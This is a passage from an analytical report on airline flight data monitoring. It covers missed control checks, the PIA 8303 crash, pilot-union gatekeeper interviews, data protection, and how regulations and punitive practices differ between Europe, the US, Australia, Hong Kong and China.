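The definitions differ slightly because the survey also included spoilers on aircraft whose manufacturers require pilots to check them. The NBAA press release describes the 2% as flights without "a full, valid check", which could be read to include the partial checks, but in the survey the 2% are flights on which no required control moved through its full range.

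Partial checks were thus fairly common, but the Bedford crew's behaviour was far from typical. A few crews in the survey may still have behaved similarly. The surveyed aircraft made an average of 379 flights each, so nine aircraft flown like the Bedford jet could account for nearly every flight without a check. Hundreds of crews who each forgot once or twice a year could also produce the same total. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the published totals do not distinguish between them.

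The true rate among business jets is probably higher than the survey suggests. Its data came from operators with monitoring programmes, which only about 1% of business aircraft operators had. Operators who volunteer for monitoring are presumably more careful than the rest, and their crews know that someone may look at the recordings. However, some partial checks may have resulted from unclear instructions, since the survey team found that manufacturers described the check differently. The team could not ask the crews because the data were de-identified.

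The survey also shows how crews responded to the accident. They made no check on 2.8% of flights before it, and on an average of 1.47% after the NTSB's preliminary report in June 2014. Gulfstream also wrote to its operators that summer to remind them of the check. But the worst month was January 2013, more than a year before the accident, so part of the decline may have started earlier. By December 2015 the rate was back at about 2%. The share of flights with only a partial check or none was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. Publicity about the accident, which killed seven people, seems to have had little lasting effect.

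These figures do not apply to airliners. Airlines regularly pair pilots who have never met, which the NTSB thinks makes it harder for two people to drift into the same habit. Even so, in line operations safety audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, cited by the NTSB, observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights.

### An airline that analysed few of its flights

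On 22 May 2020, a Pakistan International Airlines Airbus A320 touched down at Karachi with its landing gear up, damaging both engines. The crew climbed away for another attempt, but the engines lost their oil and failed, and the aircraft crashed near the airport. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan published its final report, *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303* (2023), nearly three years later.

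After the 2020 PIA crash in Karachi, investigators reviewed the captain's previous 12 months of flying. According to The Friday Times' *2020 PIA Crash In Karachi Was Due To Pilot Error*, the data contained many exceedances on approach: flying too fast or too high, descending too quickly, floating too far before touchdown, and triggering ground proximity warnings. The captain had continued several unstable approaches and had not gone around once.

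The airline had a monitoring programme, but it analysed less than 5% of its flight data and had no dedicated analyst in its safety department. Most of the captain's exceedances therefore probably came to light only after the crash. Such a small sample is unlikely to reveal a pilot's habits. For example, if a hypothetical captain flies ten unstable approaches in a year and the airline analyses a random 5% of flights, there is a 60% chance that it sees none of them and only about a 9% chance that it sees two or more.

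AeroInside's *PIA A320 at Karachi on May 22nd 2020* lists the investigators' contributing causes, which include the ineffective monitoring programme and the regulator's failure to bring about "sufficient and timely improvement" in it. That wording suggests that the regulator knew the programme was weak. AIN's *AAIB Releases Preliminary Report on PK8303 A320 Crash* (2020) reports that in June 2020, after the preliminary report, the airline announced on Twitter that it had set up independent monitoring of all its flights. The announcement is not evidence that the new arrangement worked.

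### No data, unread data and ignored findings

A dangerous habit can go uncorrected because nobody recorded it, nobody analysed the recordings, or nobody acted on the analysis, and an operator gains little by fixing a step that was not the problem.

Installing a quick access recorder solves the problem of missing data, but the Bedford jet already had one. What it lacked was an analyst.

At Karachi, too, the monitoring problem was mostly unread data, since investigators could recover a year of the captain's flights that the airline had largely not analysed. An operator can also analyse its data in the wrong way, as the Boeing 767 operator did when it grouped its Bristol landings by airport instead of by runway.

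Ignored findings are the hardest to prove, because an investigator must show that someone received the information and did nothing. The regulator's role at Karachi comes closest, although it apparently failed to correct the monitoring programme, not one captain's flying. If the data the airline analysed included any of the captain's exceedances, the airline's failure to respond would be a clearer example. The business aviation survey is a milder example, since thousands of operators could read about the missing checks at Bedford and the overall rate barely changed.

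### Why accidents cannot supply the rates

Investigators examine the records only of crews who crashed, so they learn nothing about crews with the same habit who did not. An estimate based on the Bedford jet alone would have put the rate of missing control checks at 90%, about 45 times the rate in the survey. Only a count across many operators could correct that. The Bedford crew had taken off safely 157 times without any check, because the check matters only when something is wrong with the controls.

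Investigators also search with hindsight, which makes it easy to find a lapse on earlier flights. If half of all airline flights include an intentional deviation from procedure, and those deviations are spread evenly, almost any crew's previous ten flights would include at least one. An earlier lapse is therefore weak evidence unless it closely resembles what went wrong on the accident flight.

By that standard, the Bedford finding is strong, because investigators looked for the check that would have revealed the lock and had a clear rule for deciding whether the crew had made it. The Karachi captain's record is harder to interpret. High, fast approaches are plainly related to that accident, but crews everywhere continue nearly all their unstable approaches, so his failure to go around does not set him apart. Comparing his record with those of the airline's other A320 captains over the same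 12 months would help show whether he was unusually careless or the airline had a wider problem.

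## Crew interviews: finding out why an event happened

The survey of business aircraft measured how often crews skipped or shortened the control check, but the data did not include names, so the survey team could not ask crews why. A few dozen phone calls might have shown whether carelessness or unclear manuals mattered more. Airlines avoid this problem by letting a gatekeeper identify the crew for a limited time.

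### The call

The CAA and the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department publish almost identical sample agreements between an airline and its pilots' union. The CAA based its version on one that a British airline had long used. In a hypothetical case under such an agreement, the software flags a flight because the flaps reached their landing position at 600 feet on approach, although the airline requires this by 1,000 feet.

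An analyst first checks that the reading is genuine, then looks for an air safety report on the same event. If the crew have filed one, the monitoring group leaves the event to the airline's ordinary safety staff, who know the crew's names from the report. Otherwise the group decides whether it needs to hear from the crew. The group consists of the monitoring manager, a trainer from each fleet, a recording engineer, someone from flight operations and the union's representatives.

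A union representative then finds out who flew the aircraft and calls the captain, and may also call the first officer if the way the two pilots worked together seems to matter. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department says the caller should ask about air traffic control, weather, technical faults, awkward procedures, other traffic and lapses by the crew. In this case the captain might say that a controller offered a shorter route to the runway, which left the aircraft high and fast. The representative passes the explanation to the group without the captain's name, and the group can check whether other crews who flew the shorter route also set their flaps late.

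The representative may also use the call to remind the pilot of a company procedure, or to pass on congratulations for a well-handled emergency. If the event was serious enough to need an air safety report, the representative encourages the pilot to file one late, with a promise that the airline will not hold it against them. The CAA says this works very well and that pilots almost always accept the advice good-naturedly, but it gives no figures.

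In Europe, crews are legally required to report certain occurrences within 72 hours. According to official guidance quoted by the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, this period begins when the person becomes aware of the occurrence, so pilots who learn from the call that they had a reportable occurrence have 72 hours from then to report it.

When an event is too serious for a phone call, senior union officials formally interview the pilots. These officials are also recent training captains or instructors at the airline, which must first accept them as interviewers. They present management's view to the pilots, then send the airline a written report. If the airline or the union still has concerns, the union considers whether to give up the pilot's anonymity.

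A pilot who refuses to cooperate at this stage loses the union's protection. The union representative agrees to let the airline contact the pilot directly and decide what to do next. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to take the call, but not necessarily a reason to say much.

### Who sees the names, and for how long

The sample agreement and the Hong Kong guidance around it give each group of staff a different view of the data.

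| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Union representative | Finds the crew's names when the group wants a call |
| Replay technician | Loads recordings and checks their identification, but cannot change event limits |
| Maintenance engineers | See which aircraft it was, but may not use this to find or contact the crew |
| Operations managers | See data without names and can add comments |
| System administrator | Sees everything in the system |

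The last row is easy to overlook. Pilots have to trust whoever runs the computers as well as the person who makes the calls.

The agreement does not say when the airline must delete the names. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department lets each airline set its own period, but advises keeping the complete data until staff have dealt with an event and reviewed the result. After that, a smaller set is enough, though the airline may keep a representative sample of whole flights. American airlines in the 1990s were stricter, usually removing names within seven days and destroying the detailed recordings within 30.

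An airline that deletes crew names after seven days has little time to call the crew. The European forum surveyed 46 aircraft operators in autumn 2023, and 80% said they took between one and seven days to go from collecting data to producing an analysis. Another 15% took longer than a week. An airline that needed the full seven days would rarely reach a crew before the names were deleted.

Deleting names early also hides patterns. Suppose one pilot flies unstable approaches in March, June and September. If the airline deletes the name each time, the monitoring group sees three events but cannot tell that the same pilot flew all three. Investigators at Karachi could assemble a year of the captain's exceedances only because the recordings could still be linked to him.

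Removing the names does not always hide the crew either. For this reason, databases often give only the month of a flight. The forum warns that if the weather was unusual enough, someone may still be able to work out the date by combining an exceedance with weather records, and then find the crew.

### The circle of confidence

The forum calls the people who can see identified data the "circle of confidence". In the American programmes of the 1990s this was ideally one gatekeeper, but the forum argues in its December 2024 document that safety analysts, including the safety manager, may also need to be in it. An analyst studying a pilot's report has to see the recorded events to decide which are relevant. These might include other events on the same flight, or similar ones on earlier flights by the same aircraft.

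The forum would exclude anyone who can punish a pilot or affect a pilot's career, which normally means managers in flight operations and training. Other departments should get data without names unless the airline has agreed a procedure for exceptions. An airline can have several circles of people, each with access to different information.

Sharing interviews with only a few people probably makes pilots more candid, but the airline may then struggle to use what they say. For instance, a manager who has to pay for extra training may not be convinced by an explanation without the recording. The forum thinks airlines should start with strict protection where trust is low and relax it as trust grows. The effects on candor and usefulness are both plausible, but the forum gives no measurements of either.

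Its survey suggests that combining sources has become normal. Of the 46 operators, 98% used flight data together with occurrence reports when managing risks, though operators in a 2018 survey had named time and resources as the main obstacles to doing so. Only 17% of the 46 combined flight data with information on fatigue or air traffic.

The 98% figure is weak evidence of how thoroughly operators do this. Operators with good programmes may have been more likely to answer, and an operator that only occasionally looked up a recording after a serious report could presumably have said yes. The forum says matching the two sources by hand is so slow that airlines without an automatic link cannot practically do it for every event.

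In one of its case studies, a crew reported that their aircraft had swung sharply to the right at high speed after landing at a large European airport and had almost left the runway. The airline's monitoring team then studied two months of landings and found many pilots using the nosewheel steering well above 60 knots, against the manufacturer's recommendation. When an aircraft brakes hard, the steering system can suddenly allow the wheel to turn much further than before, and the pilot may not have time to react.

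The safety department had not known about the habit. The report alone might have looked like one crew's bad landing, and no exceedance had drawn attention to the steering. The forum does not explain why so many pilots had started to steer this way, but a call could answer that kind of question.

### When anonymity ends

The sample agreement makes two exceptions for pilots whose events nobody has reported. The first covers repeated events by the same pilot when the monitoring group thinks training would help. The union representative consults the manager of that aircraft fleet and then invites the pilot to take the training, which the airline arranges. The second covers more worrying repeated events, or a single event in which the pilot seriously endangered the aircraft. The airline can then ask the union to withdraw the pilot's anonymity, and the representative and senior union officials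 consider the request. The union says in the agreement that it "cannot condone unreasonable, negligent or dangerous pilot behaviour".

Pilots' unions want this control because they fear managers will use the recordings to punish their members, as pilots told GAO in 1997. An airline could object that a union has an obvious interest in protecting a colleague, and that passengers should not depend on its judgement. The agreement only partly addresses this objection, because the union will "normally consider" withdrawing protection but is not obliged to agree.

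The CAA thinks it would be irresponsible to promise complete confidentiality when a pilot remains a serious danger. It accepts that any exception can discourage other pilots from speaking openly, and says that an airline may have to weigh the chance of a repeat against the loss of trust. It says such cases are extremely rare because a crew usually agrees to file a report after the call.

The Hong Kong regulator's guidance rules out considering disciplinary action at any stage of this process, but the CAA's 2013 edition allows it for gross negligence or wilful violation, which fits the usual definition of just culture. Pilots who read the Hong Kong wording might expect more protection than the law would provide, because the same guidance says elsewhere that gross negligence may require formal action.

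### Investigators, courts and data protection

No agreement between an airline and a union binds an accident investigator. European law gives the investigator in charge immediate access to recordings and free access to the airline's relevant records, regardless of confidentiality rules. Investigators must keep professional secrecy. The forum advises airlines to preserve the complete files after an accident or serious incident, which means stopping the usual deletion of names.

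The CAA explains that a person suing an airline after an accident can also obtain relevant monitoring data, including data from other flights, and that police can get it with a court order. Once someone expects a lawsuit, removing names from the records can be contempt of court, so routine deletion protects pilots only if it happens before anything goes wrong.

An airline has reasons both to keep data and to delete it. In Britain, an injured passenger normally has three years to sue and a customer with a contract claim has six, so old recordings may help an airline defend itself. But the CAA warns that an airline could be liable if it held data that would have revealed a problem and never analysed it. Data protection law also requires the airline to keep personal data no longer than necessary.

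Whether that law still applies after names are removed depends on whether anyone can trace the flight to its crew. The CAA treated monitoring data as personal even after de-identification, since an airline could compare it with crew rosters. The forum considers the law not to apply if the airline has removed everything that could identify a pilot, directly or indirectly. These positions are closer than they look, because European law still counts coded data as personal when someone with additional information could decode it. If a gatekeeper holds the key, the data would therefore remain personal until the airline destroyed the key, and perhaps longer if the rosters made the flight recognisable.

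Pilots also have the right to see their own data and have errors corrected, which is another reason to check an event before calling anyone. But every flight has at least two pilots, and the airline cannot give one of them a copy if this would harm the other's rights.

A pilot's consent is a weak legal basis for monitoring because an employee may not feel free to refuse an employer. The forum says airlines can instead rely on their legal duty to monitor flights. That duty does not cover other uses of the recordings, such as comparing how much fuel pilots use, so the airline needs a separate justification for those.

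### Managers who want names for training

Airlines have a reasonable argument for giving pilots' names to their training departments. If one pilot repeatedly lands too far along the runway, a general reminder to 2,000 pilots is a poor remedy. A union could reply that the people who train pilots also test them, and a poor test result can damage a career.

The forum describes a compromise in which one trusted person in the training department sees the details and writes a training plan for an instructor, who doesn't receive the recordings or an account of the event. At another airline, the safety department keeps the results of such training separate from the pilot's ordinary training file if confidential data prompted the request. According to the CAA, an airline can easily fit a first officer into extra training without anyone noticing, but doing the same for a captain is harder.

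Some airlines send the data directly to the pilot instead of through a manager. One gives each captain a monthly summary with 21 measures of their approaches, which only the captain and the programme's trustees can see. This may help pilots whose flying has drifted without their noticing, but the forum worries that some will "fly the recorder", concentrating on their figures at the expense of good decisions. It thinks the risk is greater if managers use the figures to make decisions about individual pilots.

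### How far to trust the answers

The most obvious weakness of crew interviews is that pilots forget. A short-haul pilot called a week after a flight may have flown 15 or 20 approaches since, and a landing that seemed ordinary is hard to remember. For this reason, the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department advises calling as early as possible. Under the sample agreement, the monitoring group meets only once a month, so an airline that waited for the meeting before deciding to call could lose several weeks.

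Some pilots cannot recall an event because they never noticed it. When one airline introduced a new type of turboprop, its software detected several stall warnings that had lasted less than a second. The airline discussed every event with the pilots concerned. In some cases the crew had not noticed the warning, which was useful to know but could not explain why it had occurred.

The recordings also showed that most of the events had happened in turbulence after take-off from one airport with unusual terrain, where the new aircraft flew lower than its predecessor. The airline raised the take-off climb speed on the manufacturer's advice and added these conditions to simulator training. The number of events fell to zero within eight months.

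Showing pilots the recording can help them remember, and both regulators suggest using graphs or animations in some interviews. Seeing the data can also lead pilots to fit their explanation to it. A caller could reduce this risk by asking for the pilot's own account first. Animations are not always accurate because the software calculates some of the values they show from other data, so the forum advises against letting pilots use them without an expert's help.

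The interviews also cover few flights. British Airways telephoned the captain after about one flight in a thousand in the 1990s, while the airline in the Cranfield study recorded about 30 exceedances per thousand flights. If British Airways had a similar rate, its calls would have covered about one exceedance in 30. Under the sample agreement, the monitoring group is to watch the number of calls, because pilots may take them less seriously if they become frequent.

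The larger problem is that nobody calls the crews of ordinary flights. Suppose that four out of five pilots who landed too far along a runway mention a late change of runway. This suggests a cause only if late changes were less common among pilots who landed normally. To find out, the airline would need air traffic records or calls to some crews who had no event.

A representative who is also a pilot is probably the best person to get an honest account, because they understand the job and cannot impose a punishment. But the representative may also be calling to correct the pilot, and could later help decide whether to withdraw the pilot's anonymity. A pilot who knows this has a reason to emphasise the weather or the controller's actions. The monitoring group then hears the representative's summary and cannot question the pilot directly.

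The group should therefore treat an explanation as tentative until it has checked it against other evidence. One operator noticed a sharp rise in flights that were still climbing or descending faster than 1,500 feet per minute with 1,000 feet to go before levelling off. It compared the recordings with safety reports, interviewed crew members and consulted other operators. It then told monitoring pilots to call "2 to go" 2,000 feet before the target altitude, and tracked vertical speeds to see whether the call helped.

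This kind of follow-up tests the remedy but not necessarily the explanation, because a call-out might help both crews who were distracted and crews who misjudged the climb. To test the interviews themselves, an airline would need a record of the flight made at the time. For example, it could call crews a week after an observer had flown with them and compare their answers with the observer's notes.

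## Laws and agreements: where monitoring is required, voluntary or used to punish

An airline and its pilots' union can agree on who may contact a crew about its flight data, but national law determines whether the airline must monitor its flights. Most of the governments compared below require monitoring and tell airlines to protect crews. The United States leaves the decision to each airline. China made recorders compulsory in 1997, and for years afterwards airlines there used the data to punish pilots.

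### The international standard

Most national rules follow Annex 6, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards for operating aircraft. Since 2005, Annex 6 has required operators of aeroplanes above 27,000 kg, about a third of the maximum weight of an Airbus A320, to "establish and maintain a flight data analysis programme". According to an ICAO conference paper, Annex 6 also requires these programmes to be "non-punitive" and to protect the sources of the data.

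According to Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), "non-punitive" meant that an airline could not use monitoring data to discipline a pilot, and a regulator could not use it to penalise an airline. Protecting the sources meant keeping the data from the public and using it only for safety.

In 2001 ICAO adopted a standard requiring flight data monitoring for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg. The threshold was a compromise to spare operators of smaller aircraft the cost, and ICAO only recommended monitoring for aeroplanes between 20,000 and 27,000 kg. From 2027 the standard will also cover newly built aeroplanes above 15,000 kg with more than 19 passenger seats. The ATR 72, a turboprop with about 70 seats, weighs at most about 23,000 kg, so the standard has not covered it. It will cover new ATR 72s but not those already flying.

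A government that does not comply with an ICAO standard must formally notify ICAO of the difference. A country such as the United States can therefore keep flight data monitoring voluntary.

### Six sets of rules

| Place | Required? | Aircraft covered | Who holds the data | Protection for crews | Regulator's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Commercial aeroplanes above 27,000 kg, and some offshore helicopters | Airline | Non-punitive; airline must protect crew identity | Inspects programmes |
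| United Kingdom | Yes | Commercial aeroplanes above 27,000 kg | Airline | Non-punitive; agreements between airlines and unions | Inspects programmes |
| Hong Kong | Yes | Aeroplanes above 27,000 kg, and from 2027 new ones above 15,000 kg with more than 19 seats | Airline | Non-punitive; agreement with pilots | Must accept the airline's safety programme, including monitoring |
| Australia | Yes | Aircraft specified in regulation 119.195 | Airline | Non-punitive; only listed people may learn a name | Can require identities, but a directive limits how it uses them |
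| United States | No | Those the airline enrols | Airline | No FAA enforcement based on an approved programme's data, except for criminal or deliberate acts | Combined trend data |
| China | Yes | All airliners that can carry the recorder | Airline and, by 2022, the regulator | Left to each airline as of 2009 | Collects flight data from all fleets |

Britain kept the EU regulation after Brexit, so British airlines have the same duty and weight limit as EU airlines. Later EU changes to the regulation do not automatically apply in Britain.

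*Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), published by Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), lists who may learn a crew member's identity. They include people who analyse the data, a pilot the airline appoints to talk to crews, and anyone the crew member approves in writing. CASA and anyone else with legal authority can also require the name. An airline may hire a contractor to run the programme but remains accountable for it.

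The American protection is narrower than ICAO's idea of "non-punitive" because it binds only the FAA. The FAA promised it to airlines by letter in 1995 and made it a regulation in 2001, but it covers only FAA-approved programmes. What the airline itself may do to a pilot depends on its agreement with the union.

### Which reports the law requires

Governments regulate occurrence reports separately from monitoring, so a country can require one and leave the other voluntary. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots to report the occurrences on an official list and airlines to pass those reports on to the national authority. Each country must also run a voluntary reporting system for everything else. The crew of an ATR 72 must report a listed occurrence, but their airline need not analyse the recording of that flight, as it would have to for an Airbus A320.

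American law requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents. Flight data monitoring and Aviation Safety Action Programs are voluntary for airlines.

Under European law, the regulator also receives individual reports but does not routinely receive individual recordings. An airline that finds 50 late flap settings in its data can deal with them internally unless they qualify as reportable occurrences.

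The laws on occurrence reporting and flight data monitoring protect pilots differently. Regulation 376/2014 stops an employer from penalising someone for an occurrence that they or a colleague reported, with the usual just-culture exceptions. The rule that monitoring must be non-punitive lists no such exceptions, although airlines and unions usually write some into their agreements. In 2025 the EU's aviation regulator adopted changes that align the protection of crew identity in monitoring programmes with the protection of people who report occurrences.

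Once a crew have filed a report, the recording of the event is no longer anonymous. ICAO's *Guidance on the Establishment of a Flight Data Analysis Program (FDAP)* (2023), written by Singapore Airlines for the Asia-Pacific region, tells airlines to exclude reportable incidents from their confidentiality agreements with pilots. A pilot who files a report must therefore rely on the law that protects reporters.

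### Does compulsion produce good monitoring?

The FAA's project manager predicted in 1997 that compulsory monitoring would stifle innovation and lead airlines to do only the minimum. European regulators adopted a requirement that took effect in 2005 and became EU law in 2008, so the prediction can be checked against many years of European experience.

Requiring monitoring clearly brings in more operators than leaving it voluntary. Monitoring did spread without compulsion, from about 25 airlines worldwide in 1993 to about 70 in September 2002, with another 50 setting up programmes. But only 20 of 68 airlines in the United States took part in 2008, according to *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009). Those 20 were probably mostly large, so they must have flown well over 29% of the flights, and all the major American airlines have since joined. The voluntary approach seems to have worked worst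 for small operators. Very few companies that fly business aircraft, for example, monitored their flights at the time of the Bedford crash.

Quality is harder to compare, but the European record partly supports the project manager. In EASA's *NPA 2024-02* (2024), a notice of proposed rule changes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that many operators' programmes were "not effective enough". Its inspectors had found:

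- an operator that did not know what share of its flights the programme covered
- an operator that used the supplier's standard event definitions without adapting them to its own procedures, so the results meant little
- an operator with no event definitions at all for some phases of flight
- an operator whose limits were so loose that it recorded too few events to calculate a trend

EASA points out that the last of these operators had given up one of the main benefits of monitoring, which is noticing small deviations as they become more common.

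An evaluation that EASA published in 2021 found that many small and medium-sized operators lacked the resources to go beyond "mere compliance with the rules". They had few staff and limited expertise, used ready-made event definitions and outsourced their data processing. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department is more positive about outsourcing and suggests that small operators pool their analysis. The two views are compatible if the operator still adapts the definitions to its own procedures and acts on the results.

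EASA blames the weak programmes on the rules, which required operators to have a programme without saying how well it had to work. Inspectors who found a poor one often could not cite the operator for it. Lack of experience or advice does not explain the weak programmes, since most of these operators had been under the requirement for more than a decade and the European forum of operators had published several hundred pages of guidance since 2011.

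EASA cites several incidents in which a harmful trend went undetected because crews did not report it and the airline's flight data monitoring programme was not set up to detect it. After a serious incident involving an Air France Airbus A340 at Bogotá in March 2017, French investigators recommended that European operators at least monitor long take-offs. British investigators made a similar recommendation after a Boeing 737 incident at Kuusamo, Finland, in December 2021. These airlines had the monitoring programmes the law required, but the law did not list the hazards a programme had to cover.

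None of this establishes that voluntary programmes are better. EASA inspected only operators under its own rules, and it was arguing for stricter rules. An operator that now does the minimum might well have no programme if none were required. There is also little sign that compulsion stifled innovation, since European airlines have developed, for example, the monthly reports that let captains compare their own approaches. The project manager was probably right about small operators but wrong about ambitious ones.

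### Europe's new targets

EASA responded by defining what a working programme must achieve. Its *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) adopted the changes on 2 December 2025, but the older text remains in force until they take effect on 1 January 2028. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) sets out the main targets.

| Task | Target from 2028 |
|---|---|
| Notice that an aircraft has stopped supplying data | Within 10 flights or 22 days, whichever the airline prefers |
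| Fix the fault | Within 120 days |
| Process the data | For at least 80% of collected flights, within 22 days or before the aircraft has made 10 more flights, whichever the airline prefers |
| Keep the data | At least until the airline has analysed the valid significant events |

Airlines must also cover a minimum set of risks and define events to include both deviations from normal practice and occurrences serious enough to report to the authority. On request, they must give the authority documents on how they check the quality of the information they share.

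These requirements are modest. An aircraft that makes five flights a day could complete 600 flights in the 120 days an airline has to fix a fault. If the airline took the full 22 days to process a flight's data, it would also call the crew too late for them to remember much.

EASA softened several proposals after consultation. It received 133 comments on monitoring from 17 organisations. Aeroplane operators and their associations sent 95 of them, and a pilot association sent only three. EASA had proposed a collection target for each aeroplane but replaced it with one for the whole fleet. This is easier for airlines with fewer than 20 aeroplanes, because an airline can meet a fleet-wide target even if one aircraft supplies little data.

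The targets are technically non-binding, because an airline may show that it complies with the law in another way, but inspectors can still measure a weak programme against them. EASA expects the costs to be small, though proportionally slightly higher for small airlines. It plans no evaluation beyond its usual inspections and contacts with the industry, so it may be difficult to tell later whether the targets improved monitoring or only the paperwork.

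### Compulsory recorders and punished pilots in China

In 1997 the Civil Aviation Administration of China ordered airlines to fit quick access recorders or equivalent equipment to every aircraft that could carry them. It mainly wanted faster incident investigations, because sending a crash-protected recorder to a laboratory took days. It said little about how airlines could use the data, so each set its own policy. By 2009 more than 90% of airliners in China had the equipment, a far higher share than the voluntary American approach had achieved.

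Many airlines used the data to discipline pilots. Rosenkrans compares how a typical Chinese airline treated hard landings with the policy Shanghai Airlines adopted after a reform.

| Load at touchdown | Typical airline | Shanghai Airlines after its reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 g or less (minor) | Counselling | Trend monitoring only, if the crew reported the landing |
| 1.6 g (moderate) | Discipline, which could include a fine, suspension and naming the crew to other pilots | Counselling; managers do not learn the names if the crew reported the landing |
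| 1.8 g (severe) | As for 1.6 g | Discipline, but no naming if the crew reported the landing and it was not a repeat |
| 2.0 g (severe hard landing) | As for 1.6 g | Suspension, retraining, naming and possibly a fine, even if the crew reported it |

Above 2.0 g, or if the aircraft was damaged, the regulator investigated separately.

The typical limits were strict. In the CAA's worked example, first officers' landings averaged 1.75 g. More than half of those landings could have led to discipline at a Chinese airline that measured landings in the same way.

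Shanghai Airlines started its programme in 2000. Fan Hai-xiang, who ran the airline's flight training centre, told Rosenkrans that middle managers summoned and punished pilots, and that notices to other crews named them. Pilots then said as little as possible in interviews, to avoid trouble for themselves or their colleagues. The information they did give was often two or three weeks old.

Some people at ICAO were apparently unaware of these practices. An ICAO Assembly paper, written when the first Chinese programmes were several years old, described systems for collecting safety data, including flight data analysis, as "without exception, confidential and non-punitive". The Chinese regulator did know of the practices, and in 2003 it had urged airlines to create non-punitive programmes.

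Shanghai Airlines tried a new policy in 2005 and fully adopted it in 2006. Under it, a crew escaped discipline for a minor or moderate exceedance if they reported the event within 48 hours, the recording confirmed their account, and they had not had a related exceedance in the previous 12 months. Senior managers would not give up naming crews after the most serious events. Middle managers objected to losing the names of crews involved in less serious ones. One manager, responsible for two Boeing 737 fleets, asked who had made a mistake and explained that he would do nothing in his own fleets if the pilot belonged to another manager's.

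Crews filed 4 reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. The airline said the exceedance rate did not rise over this time, so pilots were evidently reporting more of what happened. From 2005 to 2007 the airline issued 77 notices to its pilots and named crews in nine of them.

This seems like strong evidence that fear of punishment had kept pilots from reporting. It seems stronger than the survey of commercial pilots, in which fear had little to do with whether they reported errors, because most of those pilots may have worked for airlines that rarely punished anyone. If so, the survey could not show what happens when punishment is routine.

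However, the new policy also rewarded crews for reporting what the recorder would show anyway. Hard landings, steep banks, high sink rates, long landings and flap overspeeds made up 92% of the reports, and software can detect all of them. The other 8% covered everything else, including suggestions. Pilots also filed many reports when they only suspected that an event had crossed a limit, as a cautious pilot would to qualify for protection. The airline probably gained timely explanations of recorded events, but there is little sign that it heard more about hazards that the recorder misses, such as fatigue or misheard clearances.

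Other Chinese airlines changed more slowly. In 2009 Fang Jun of the regulator acknowledged that some still used the data mainly to punish pilots, and said that a forthcoming document would limit the programmes to improving safety. Airlines then sent the regulator monthly trends without names. The regulator seldom looked at individual flights but kept the right to do so.

By 2022 it was collecting and analysing flight data from all Chinese fleets, as China told ICAO's member states in ICAO's *Promoting Big Data Analysis in Identifying and Sharing Operational Risks* (2022). The paper gives examples from three airports in the mountainous south-west:

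- At Cangyuan, which opened in December 2016, aircraft of several airlines received ground proximity warnings at nearly the same place and height. The warnings were false, because the terrain database on the aircraft was out of date. They stopped after the manufacturer updated it in March 2018.
- At Daocheng, 86 of 101 flights that followed a satellite-era departure route on autopilot in 2018 banked more than 30 degrees in the same turn, and one reached 38.7 degrees. The authorities suspended the procedure and redesigned it.
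- At Dali, where pilots add speed on approach to guard against sudden changes in the wind, an analysis of 2,697 Boeing 737 flights led to advice to add no more than 18 knots.

The regulator's wider view was valuable because an individual airline might have had only a few flights to Cangyuan and treated each warning separately. At Daocheng, disciplining pilots for steep banks would have meant blaming them for a turn that the autopilot was flying along the published route. The paper does not explain how the regulator protects the names of crews whose data it collects, which may matter to pilots who remember the earlier punishments.

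### Flying to avoid the limit

If exceedances lead to punishment, pilots have a reason to avoid them even when another choice would be safer. Fan said that before the reform at Shanghai Airlines, captains flew more of the flights themselves because the airline also punished them for a first officer's mistakes. First officers got less practice as a result. He said captains became comfortable handing over the controls again after the policy changed. Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain in China, said that pilots who knew the "QAR police" were watching flew by the book at the expense of their judgement.

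This is testimony rather than a study, and it comes from Fan, who designed the reform and wanted other airlines to copy it, and Hankins, his co-author on a conference presentation. Neither gave figures. The European forum's worry that pilots might "fly the recorder" is also an opinion, though it comes from people who see the data. Their agreement makes the effect plausible, but none of them measured how often it happens.

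Punishing pilots who exceed a hard-landing limit could encourage them to keep the aircraft in the air a little longer for a gentler touchdown. At 140 knots, each extra second uses about 72 metres of runway. An airline might then see fewer hard landings and more long ones, and wrongly credit the punishments with improving safety.

Airlines could look for this avoidance in their own recordings. Where pilots can watch the value on an instrument, as with airspeed or bank angle, avoidance should leave an unusual number of flights just inside the limit, while better flying would be more likely to shift the whole distribution. Pilots cannot watch the touchdown load, so for hard landings airlines would look instead for a rise in long landings or a fall in the share of landings flown by first officers. Shanghai Airlines could have made these comparisons if it had kept recordings from before and after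 its 2005 reform.

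## Statistical studies: do exceedance rates predict accidents?

Chinese airlines that fined pilots for hard landings and French investigators who wanted airlines to monitor long take-offs both assumed that fewer minor events would mean fewer accidents. The assumption is plausible but hard to test, because airliner accidents are so rare and airlines seldom publish their exceedance rates. Studies that compare airlines therefore mostly use incidents, which are occurrences short of an accident that affected safety or could have done so. Other researchers calculate the probability of an accident from how aircraft fly on routine flights.

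### The accident triangle

The assumption that minor events predict accidents is older than flight recorders. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. The triangle suggests that the ratio is stable, so a count of minor events gives an estimate of the serious ones. It also suggests that minor and serious events have the same causes, so removing the causes of minor events will prevent serious ones.

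The idea of shared causes has some support in aviation. *Risk Indicators and Their Link With Air Carrier Safety* (Biggs, Hamilton and Monroe, 1991) states that the events leading to a minor accident often differ only slightly from those leading to a disaster. For example, TWA Flight 514 crashed after a mistake that another crew had narrowly survived.

A stable ratio is much less likely, because some kinds of event lead to accidents far more often than others. The next table shows an invented airline that records only long landings and stall warnings.

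| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long landings (1 in 1,000,000 leads to an accident) | 1,000 | 500 |
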